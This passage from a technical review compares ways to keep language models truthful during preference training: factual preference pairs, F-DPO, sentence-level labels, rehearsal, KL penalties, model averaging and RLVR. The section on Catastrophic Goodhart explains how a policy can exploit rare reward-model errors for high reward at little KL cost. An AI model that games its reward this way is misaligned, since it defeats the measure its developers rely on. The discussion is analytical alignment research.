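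Djuhera and colleagues also built their own mixture, and one step nearly tests whether maths and code pairs improve truthfulness. They started with 170,000 pairs from all five sets and added 17,000 pairs on maths and code, keeping only those whose labels the reward model agreed with. TruthfulQA rose from 61.5 to 63.9 in the Llama model and from 57.6 to 58.2 in the Qwen model. But according to their breakdown, the enlarged mixture contains fewer maths and code pairs than the original, and more requests for information. Either the breakdown or the description of the added pairs must be wrong, so we can't attribute the small gains to maths and code.

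## Experiments that mix factual pairs with chat preferences

Developers can also mix chat preferences with factual pairs made by checking the claims in long answers against evidence. Lin and colleagues tried this in their main experiment, after their pilot study on biographies showed how much the origin of such pairs matters. Training on the mixture made their model more accurate with no apparent loss of quality. An independent team that repeated the work in 2026 found a smaller gain in accuracy and a clear loss of quality.

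### Factual pairs and instruction-following pairs

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers. The fine-tuned model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 instructions and graded each response from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instruction. The researchers paired the best and worst responses to each instruction and dropped ties, which left 18,454 subjective pairs.

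For the factual pairs, the model first decided whether an instruction called for factual knowledge (such as a request for a brief history of coffee) or not (such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon). A separate checker split each response to a factual instruction into single claims and compared them with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The response with the largest share of supported claims was preferred over the one with the smallest, which gave 3,315 pairs. The checker agreed only weakly with human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.34 when it ranked responses by their number of errors.

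Factual pairs made up 15% of the total, but training drew equally from the factual and chat sets. Over 500 steps of 64 pairs, it therefore used each factual pair about five times and each chat pair less than once on average. Like the maths experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, this one tested a roughly even mixture rather than a small share of checked pairs.

The win rates in the table are from AlpacaEval, measured against the model trained with standard fine-tuning and chat pairs. The other columns come from biographies of 183 people. "Factuality-aware" fine-tuning replaced the human answers to factual instructions with answers from Llama-2 itself, to avoid training the model to state facts it hadn't already learned.

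| Fine-tuning | Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard | Chat | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Standard | Factual | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Standard | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Factuality-aware | None | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Factuality-aware | Chat | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
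| Factuality-aware | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise a gain of 5.6 FActScore points, from 42.3 to 47.9, at a win rate of 51.2%, but that comparison changes both the fine-tuning and the preference pairs. After standard fine-tuning, chat pairs lowered the score by 2.4 points and adding factual pairs raised it by 2.6, which offset the whole drop. After factuality-aware fine-tuning, chat pairs lowered the score by 3.2 points and adding factual pairs raised it by 1.6, which offset half the drop.

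Training on factual pairs alone made the model more accurate, but its answers contained less information. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this as a common result of optimising for factual precision, since a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. The mixture did better. After standard fine-tuning, training on the mixture gave almost five fewer wrong claims per biography than training on chat pairs alone, and only one fewer correct claim.

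Although chat pairs reduced accuracy on some tests, they raised the FActScore on the factual questions in AlpacaEval from 38.6 to 41.6, and adding factual pairs raised it to 45.0.

### Which factual pairs to keep

Lin and colleagues discarded any factual pair whose two responses had instruction-following grades more than 0.5 apart. This keeps the factual pairs from teaching the model to prefer a true but unhelpful response over a helpful one, which would conflict with the chat pairs.

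The rule also has a drawback, because it makes the remaining pairs more like style-matched pairs. In the two-feature model described earlier, style-matched pairs alone did not stop a polished falsehood from beating a plain truth, but truth-against-style pairs did. The rule removes the starkest truth-against-style pairs. Lin and colleagues report no run without the rule, so its net effect is unknown.

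Pairing all responses that clearly differed in accuracy, instead of only the best and worst, increased the number of pairs to 5,126 but left the FActScore at 45.0. Making factual pairs from all instructions, including creative ones, raised the FActScore to 46.8 but cut the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### A weaker result in the reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained four of the 70-billion-parameter models. Training on chat pairs again made biographies less accurate, lowering the FActScore from 53.9 to 51.6. Factuality-aware fine-tuning followed by training on both kinds of pairs gave 54.2, a gain of 2.6 points over the standard recipe, compared with 5.6 in the original experiment. But the resulting model won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 51.2% originally.

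The cause of the lower win rate is unclear. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, and they had to replace the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and the judge, which OpenAI had retired. The factual pairs may not be the cause, because the factuality-aware model already had a lower win rate than the standard one before DPO (19.3% compared with 26.1%).

### Flipping labels and adding a margin

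Lin and colleagues added other pairs but left the chat pairs unchanged. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, F-DPO, that also corrects the chat pairs. F-DPO needs only a true-or-false label for each response. If the preferred response is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. If both are true or both are false, it keeps the original preference.

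F-DPO then demands a larger margin from pairs in which a true response beats a false one:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × (d − λh) ), where d = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))

Here h is 1 when the preferred response is true and the rejected one is false, and 0 when both have the same label. When h is 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The main experiments use a λ of 100.

In practice, the extra margin keeps factual pairs at nearly full weight in the gradient throughout training. A pair's weight is sigmoid(β(λh − d)). If β is 0.1 and training has raised d to 10, an ordinary pair has a weight of sigmoid(−1), or 0.27, while a factual pair has a weight of sigmoid(9), or 0.9999. The factual pair's weight falls to one half only when d reaches 100, by which point the odds of the true response over the false one have grown by a factor of about 10⁴³.

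The size of this effect depends on β, which Chaduvula and colleagues do not report. If β were 0.01, the weights at the same point would be 0.48 and 0.71, a much smaller difference.

The data came from Skywork Reward-Preference, a set of about 80,000 pairs rated by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response, and a language model rewrote some of the true responses to include two or three plausible errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000, a true response was preferred to a false one; in 15,000, both responses were true; and in 10,000, both were false.

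GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers to held-out prompts for factuality, from 0 to 10. The table shows the hallucination rate, the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
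| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | – | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven, though Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before training. Chaduvula and colleagues tested flipping and the margin separately on five models. Each helped all five, and combining them worked best for four.

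The margin may work so well alone because it also keeps misordered pairs from having much effect. If a false response is the winner and nobody flips the pair, h is −1, and with β at 0.1 the formula gives the pair a weight of about 0.00005 at the start of training. On this reading, "margin only" training effectively leaves out the raters' mistakes, while flipping turns them into useful training pairs.

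When Chaduvula and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on a quarter of the data, its hallucination rate fell from 7.2% to 5.0%. With either half or all of the data, it fell to 1.2%. But they shrank the whole data set, so the test doesn't show how few factual pairs a large set of chat pairs would need. Leaving out the pairs with two false responses had no consistent effect, as the rate rose in three models and fell in two.

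### How far to trust the F-DPO results

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could improve its score by learning to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings on a sample of answers, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

The factuality score also seems to measure more than factuality. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The standard DPO model goes along with the request and gets 1 out of 10, on the grounds that its answer promotes illegal acts. The F-DPO model mostly refuses and gets 9. Some of the measured drop in hallucinations may therefore come from more refusals.

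The standard DPO baseline may also be unusually weak. Chaduvula and colleagues balanced the kinds of pairs before flipping any, so standard DPO may have trained on more pairs whose preferred answer was false than the original Skywork data would have supplied. That would exaggerate the harm from ordinary preference data.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the same judge found few errors in most models' answers, so F-DPO had little to correct. Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 2.0% to 1.4%, a difference of about five answers out of 805. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, although it had improved the most on the held-out prompts. Its helpfulness score also fell, from 8.21 to 8.00.

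The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA, because its multiple-choice scoring doesn't use GPT-4o-mini. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one true answer a higher probability than any false one. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. With 500 questions, F-DPO's 8.5-point gain over the starting model is unlikely to be chance. But this result covers only one model and tests choosing answers rather than writing them.

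### Responses that are partly true

A binary label fits long answers poorly. In the biographies from Lin and colleagues, usually more than half of the claims were wrong, so even the winner of a factual pair could contain many errors. Training on whole responses makes the winner's errors more likely along with its correct claims, and makes the loser's correct claims less likely.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each sentence in a response as true or false. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each conditional on the text before it, so the DPO loss can include some sentences and leave out others. Mask-DPO leaves out false sentences in the preferred response and true sentences in the rejected one. If the preferred response has four true sentences and one false one, training raises the probability of the four true sentences and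 leaves the false one out of the loss.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on about 8,000 factual questions and tested on questions about other topics. The share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the mask. The annotating model that chose the training pairs also graded these answers. When FActScore was the grader, the mask raised the score only from 23.4% to 25.6%.

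The gain again came partly from shorter answers. On biographies, wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues used no chat preferences, so their experiment doesn't show whether sentence labels would protect accuracy when mixed with chat preferences.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, mixed factual preferences with chat preferences. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that labels single responses as good or bad instead of comparing two. This makes sentences easy to label, because they don't need counterparts in another response. For one part of the loss, they labeled a whole response as good if its F1 score was above 0.75. F1 rewards both accuracy and detail, here with a target of 100 claims. For the other part, they treated each sentence as a continuation of the text before it, and labeled it as good only if evidence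 supported every claim in it.

They added chat preferences from UltraFeedback and tested the ingredients on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one round of training:

| Training | F1 | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Chat data only | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| Factual data only | 61.3 | 65.7% |
| Both, with whole-response labels | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| Both, with sentence labels as well | 77.1 | 78.4% |

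Chat data alone lowered the share of supported claims by 7.5 points. Adding factual data with sentence labels more than reversed the loss, which illustrates anchoring well. Factual data alone did worst because the model overfitted and often repeated itself, so the chat data also protected the model against these problems.

After three rounds, each with fresh responses, F1 reached 86.5 and the model's helpfulness score rose from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10. Most of the F1 gain came from longer answers. The average number of claims doubled from 67 to 135, while the share of claims that were supported rose only to 79.6%, so a typical answer contained about 28 unsupported claims instead of 15.

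Amatya and colleagues confirmed part of this work. They found that the version of Llama 3 that Huang and Chen released produced 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the original model. When they retrained Gemma without the chat data, F1 fell, as it had in the original test.

They also applied five factuality methods, including those of Lin and colleagues and of Huang and Chen, to the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. Neither of these two significantly improved the precision of long answers or accuracy on TruthfulQA. The runs trained only small adapters and used less computing power than the original work. More importantly for anchoring, the starting model had already been through preference training. The test therefore measured whether factual training improves a finished chat model, not whether factual pairs limit drift during chat training.

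The evidence used to check claims can also affect the results more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

### Whether accuracy should overrule raters

F-DPO follows the factuality labels whenever they conflict with a rater's preference. Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend that principle in *Position*. They argue that people say they want accurate answers but, when rating responses, reward what feels right given their existing beliefs. For example, people in rich countries tend to underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, and a model trained on their approval would learn to give similarly low estimates.

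Kazeev and Phan therefore want accuracy to be a constraint that no amount of approval can outweigh. Raters' preferences would still decide tone, local conventions, and value trade-offs that no outside benchmark can settle. They respond to the objection that this standard is itself a product of one culture by arguing that accuracy can be checked against reality, while the only thing to check about a preference is how many people share it.

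Chaduvula and colleagues warn that overriding preferences may conflict with what users want from subjective or creative requests. They recommend their method, F-DPO, for factual, information-seeking and safety-critical tasks rather than open-ended writing.

The two positions are closer than they look. Kazeev and Phan object to a model asserting what it internally represents as false. They would let it write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. A story about a pig on the moon asserts nothing, so their principle gives no reason to penalise it. F-DPO would penalise it, because its labelling prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to mark invented names and unverifiable statements as hallucinations. A dull reply with no invented details could then beat a good story. When Lin and colleagues made factual pairs from every instruction, the win rate fell, which suggests that this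 problem is real. Their remedy was to sort the instructions first.

The labels F-DPO uses may be no more trustworthy than the rater. GPT-4o-mini judged the Skywork responses without consulting any sources, so F-DPO often replaces the rater's opinion with GPT-4o-mini's. Kazeev and Phan instead want to measure accuracy with calibration tests and forecasting scores, which depend on what turns out to be true.

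Even a fairly good judge can add more errors than it fixes if raters seldom choose the false response. Suppose raters chose a false response over a true one in 50 of 1,000 pairs. If the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flips 40 pairs correctly and about 48 incorrectly. The large margin would give the incorrect flips nearly full weight throughout training. A developer can limit the damage by checking flagged pairs against sources before flipping them.

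## Rehearsal and KL penalties compared with added pairs

Rehearsal and KL penalties both keep a model close to how it behaved before preference training, and neither requires anyone to check an answer. They can prevent accidental losses of truthfulness. But they don't change the learned reward, as added pairs do, so a reward that favours polished falsehoods will continue to favour them.

### Rehearsal as an extra loss term

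OpenAI used rehearsal in 2022 to train InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning from human preferences had made the model worse than its base model, GPT-3, on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French–English translation. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax. OpenAI greatly reduced them by mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining text back into training, and human raters liked the model's responses about as much as before.

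*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the terms of this objective. In the notation used so far, training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) + γ × average log p(x)

where x is a piece of pretraining text and p(x) is the probability that the policy gives to it. The number γ sets the strength of rehearsal, and with γ at zero the method is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The reward and the penalty depend on the model's responses to user prompts. The rehearsal term ignores the reward model and simply makes the old text more likely.

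OpenAI found that rehearsal reduced the losses more effectively than a larger KL penalty did, but the size of the penalty still mattered. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, even with pretraining text in the mix, human ratings were poor when the KL coefficient β was 0 or 2 and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

### What each method costs in reward

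*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of these methods, by a different team from the one behind the biography experiments. The researchers chose the small model OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data was public. In each round of training, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

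The researchers then tried several remedies that need no pretraining data, including stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights and penalising changes to its outputs. All of them preserved some ability and gave up some reward. The best trade-off almost always came from model averaging, which combines the weights from before and after preference training:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

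A developer can try different values of α, between 0 and 1, without any further training.

Lin and colleagues tested rehearsal by adding pretraining text, in amounts ranging from a quarter to four times the amount of preference data. Rehearsal beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. They suspect that the sample was too small to cover everything the model could do. An ability that rarely appears in the sample gets little protection. By their token counts, the largest sample was 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. (They give 0.03%, which matches a sample a quarter of that size.)

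They tested KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO. Larger penalties preserved more ability, but averaging again gave a much better trade-off. Penalties below 0.05 were unusable because the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward, suddenly refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished.

A model can sometimes retain its old abilities without losing reward. When the researchers averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the old abilities improved, perhaps because old and new tasks rely on the same basic representations of words. They therefore let α differ between the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

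These gains are small, and the models are several years old. The tests measured skills such as translation, so they don't show whether averaging or rehearsal would keep a model from agreeing with a user's mistake.

### What rehearsal preserves

Rehearsal on pretraining text preserves errors along with knowledge. The rehearsal term is largest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 30% of the passages on some subject repeat a misconception, a model that maximizes this term will complete such passages with the misconception 30% of the time. A verifiable pair with the misconception as the rejected answer trains the model away from it, however often it appears in the pretraining text.

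A developer could rehearse only on correct answers, but those answers would need the same checking as verifiable pairs. This method also leaves out the contrast with wrong answers, and that contrast helped in the maths experiment by Pang and colleagues.

Rehearsal has an advantage over added pairs for abilities that can't be tested against an answer key. It can help preserve a model's command of Welsh or its ability to follow a long argument, because any good Welsh text or long argument can serve as training data. Verifiable pairs can protect such abilities only indirectly, if at all. Rehearsal also avoids the risk that a faulty checker will reject correct answers.

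In practice, adding pairs usually involves some rehearsal, which may explain part of the protection that Lanchantin and colleagues got from maths pairs.

### What a KL penalty does to a biased reward

Suppose that before preference training, 80% of a model's responses to some prompt are true and plain, and the other 20% are false and polished. The learned reward is 0.847 higher for the false responses, which is the gap that results when raters choose them 70% of the time. The formula for the best policy under the standard objective then gives

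odds of true over false = (0.8/0.2) × e^(−0.847/β)

With β at 1, the odds of a true response fall from 4 to 1.71, so 63% of responses are true. With β at 0.25, the odds fall to 0.13, and 12% are true. A stronger penalty reduces the drift, but no positive value of β makes the model more truthful than it was before training. Whether truthfulness rises or falls depends on how falsehood correlates with reward in the starting model's responses, as in the covariance result for sycophancy.

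Now suppose the developer adds pairs that set a true response against a more stylish one, as many as the subjective data already contained. If the true response wins 95% of the added pairs, it wins 62.5% of all such pairs, and the learned reward favours truth by ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.511. With the same β of 0.25, 97% of responses are now true.

The penalty also limits changes the developer wants. The last column of the table covers the case where both versions are true and raters prefer the polished one by the same 0.847. It shows how often the model would write the polished version, starting from 50%.

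| β | True responses without added pairs | True responses with added pairs | Polished responses when both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 63% | 87% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 97% | 97% |

A developer who doesn't add pairs can keep the model truthful only by giving up nearly all the improvement in style, but once pairs are added, weakening the KL penalty improves both truthfulness and style. The best penalty strength (β) for truthfulness therefore depends on whether the reward favors true or false answers, and a developer who hasn't measured this could make the model less truthful by either raising or lowering β.

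A developer also can't tell from the size of the KL divergence whether training has helped. A policy with 97% true responses and one with 58% both have a divergence of roughly 0.13 from the starting point.

These figures describe the best policy under the objective, which real training may not reach. They also depend on the reward learned from the added pairs carrying over to this prompt, which may not happen if the model has separate rules for chat.

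### Rare responses with extreme rewards

A real reward model scores an enormous number of possible responses, and a few may get very high rewards by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can guard against this. It treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and finds that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

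An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, such as e^(−t). If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed as well, there are policies with an average reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. To build one, take the responses with a reward above some large t and raise their combined probability to c/t. These responses alone then contribute at least c to the average reward, at a KL cost of about

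(c/t) × log( (c/t) / (chance of a reward above t in the reference model) )

Suppose c is 10 and the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. With t at 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t at 100,000, it is only 0.0025, because the policy needs to produce an extreme response only once in 10,000 responses. The rest of the time it behaves like the reference model, so its true quality can be almost unchanged. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence is about 10 for both values of t, and the penalty works as intended.

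The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average quality of the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case is more realistic, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with extreme rewards. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by about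 13.

Both reward models therefore looked light-tailed, although the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences. But light tails are not enough to protect truthfulness, because the encouraging theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality. In the worked case, the error is small and bounded, and so light-tailed, but it always favours the false responses, so weakening the penalty made the model less truthful.

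Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and suggest that this is why earlier work found quality falling under strong optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. Truth-against-style pairs address this problem directly by lowering the reward of polished falsehoods relative to plain truths. But they offer little protection against a heavy tail, because no finite set of pairs can rule out a rare response with a very large undeserved reward.

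### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

A model can also lose accuracy when nothing is wrong with the reward, because training on one task may change its behaviour on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this forgetting. If a small KL divergence reliably meant little forgetting, a developer could protect old abilities without collecting any data on them. Three recent studies reach different conclusions about whether it does.

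Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

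The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. This divergence averages over the original model's outputs, whereas the penalty in the standard objective averages over the trained model's. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models.

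Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because it reweights responses that the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in its usual style 30% of the time, correctly in a textbook style 10% of the time, and incorrectly the other 60%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the two correct styles in the same proportion, the model uses its usual style 75% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. If it instead learns to copy textbook solutions every time, it is also always right, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from the original model.

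In one of their experiments, they trained a model offline with SimPO on verifiable pairs for the chemistry questions. The preferred answers came from the supervised data, and the rejected ones were wrong answers sampled from another model. This caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as it learned, caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A fixed set of verifiable pairs written by other models could therefore itself cause forgetting, even if every label is right.

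Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, raised its exam score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the exam score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks.

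In their experiments, however, KL divergence was a weaker predictor. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. Sometimes a larger divergence went with less forgetting. For example, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU, a divergence of 39.3 went with a loss of 34.6 points, and one of 48.4 with a loss of 28.9. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may account for some of the scatter.

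A KL penalty made little difference either. Models trained with a β of 0.05 had similar gains and losses to models trained without a penalty, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Fresh data mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting when the researchers generated the answers only at the start, but little or none when they generated new ones for each pass through the prompts.

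Even if KL divergence predicts forgetting, penalizing it may not prevent forgetting. Training runs with a small divergence may share another feature that limits forgetting, such as learning from the model's own responses, and adding a penalty does not introduce that feature.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the usual penalty looks at the wrong prompts. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old task, so the divergence that matters is the one on the old task's prompts. They prove that

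loss in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The bound is loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and responses have up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points, but a D of 0.01 allows accuracy to fall from 100% to zero.

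Luo and colleagues tested the usual penalty by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. Average accuracy at the end was 52.2% with a penalty on the current task's prompts and 48.5% without it. However, they found no consistent benefit across three model sizes.

The paper's own method needs no data from old tasks. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them. Final accuracy was 67.3%, against 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods, and the divergence on old tasks was much smaller. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. The evidence comes only from vision-language models, so it may not transfer to chat.

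Other work from 2026 does not settle whether greater divergence goes with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another, but each figure came from only six training runs. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the link. When models trained for safety were then trained on school maths, their safety and helpfulness both fell as the divergence grew, though less in larger models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests a further factor. In a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning left more circuits (groups of components that carry out particular tasks) intact than supervised fine-tuning did, though it learned the new task more slowly.

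### Whether to add prompts from old tasks

A developer about to train a model on chat preferences might consider adding factual questions that the model already answers well. If the relationship found by Shenfeld and colleagues holds in preference training, these questions are not essential, because keeping the divergence small on the chat prompts should also protect the factual answers. The developer should therefore focus first on building pairs from the model's own responses. The results from Chen and colleagues also support this approach, and suggest generating new responses at least once per pass through the data.

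If Luo and colleagues are right, the old questions matter much more, because a small divergence on chat prompts is weak evidence about how much factual answers have changed, unless the two kinds of prompt are similar. The same concern applies to DPO, because its loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the pairs in the data set and doesn't directly limit how answers to other prompts change.

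When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths first and chat afterwards, maths accuracy collapsed, which fits this argument. The loss still included the reference model during the chat stage, but this didn't protect maths accuracy once the maths prompts were gone. The result isn't a strong test, because a β of 0.01 allows large changes from the reference model.

A developer could include old prompts in training without checked answers by penalising any change in the model's answers to them. This works even for questions that nobody can check. But if the model gets 20% of the old questions wrong, a penalty that prevents all change would preserve those errors. Preference pairs with known answers to the same questions can correct them.

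A KL penalty could also be combined with added pairs. The penalty could protect the model's answers to questions it always gets right, which yield no pairs, while the pairs could improve its answers to questions it sometimes gets wrong. None of these studies tried this combination. They all rewarded success on a new task, so they measured accidental forgetting rather than how well any method would resist a reward that favours falsehood.

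| Method | What it needs | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Earlier training data and the computing power to train on it again | Abilities that the sample covers, including those without an answer key | Errors in the old data, abilities that the sample barely covers, and bias in the reward |
| KL penalty | A reference model and a choice of β | The starting model's behaviour, right or wrong, mainly on the prompts used in training | The difference between good and bad changes, and forgetting on other prompts |
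| Model averaging | The weights from before and after preference training | A compromise between the old and new models | Errors that both models share, and bias in the reward |
| Added verifiable pairs | Questions with a reliable check, and both right and wrong answers to them | Correct answers wherever the model applies what it learned from the pairs | Abilities that nobody can check, and chat prompts if the model treats them separately |

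## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compared with added pairs

RLVR uses the same answer keys and tests as verifiable pairs, but applies them to responses the model writes during training. It can therefore correct mistakes that first appear during training, but it requires generating and checking responses throughout. In the maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, using fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between rewards and pairs. Online DPO on checked pairs did about as well as GRPO, and both clearly outperformed DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

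### How RLVR works

GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight.
2. A checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger push for larger advantages.

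Suppose two of eight responses to an arithmetic problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.54. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be 2.47. When the algorithm makes several updates from one batch, it usually clips them, so that once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the objective. Many versions also include a KL penalty.

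RLVR is closer to DPO than these steps suggest. Some versions, including the one that Lanchantin and colleagues used, subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct response then has an advantage of 1 − p and each wrong one −p, and the average push on the model is

p(1 − p) × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

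RLVR and DPO both use gradients of log-probabilities to contrast right and wrong answers to the same prompt, but they weight the contrast differently. DPO's weight, sigmoid(−m), depends on how far training has already separated two particular responses, while RLVR's weight, p(1 − p), depends on how often the model currently answers correctly. If chat training lowers the model's accuracy on a question from 99% to 70%, RLVR's weight on that question rises from 0.01 to 0.21.

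A fixed pair can miss such a change. Suppose a pair has taught the model to prefer a total of 143 to 133 in the theatre letter, and chat training later leads it to write 134. The margin between the two stored responses may still be wide, so the pair would do almost nothing to correct the new mistake. With RLVR, the model would write 134 in some of its samples, the checker would reject them, and the update would make 134 less likely.

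### What fresh responses cost

As with pairs made from its own responses, the model learns nothing from a prompt if its responses are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. A developer who included questions the model nearly always gets right, to guard against drift, would waste most of the computing power used on them unless accuracy fell.

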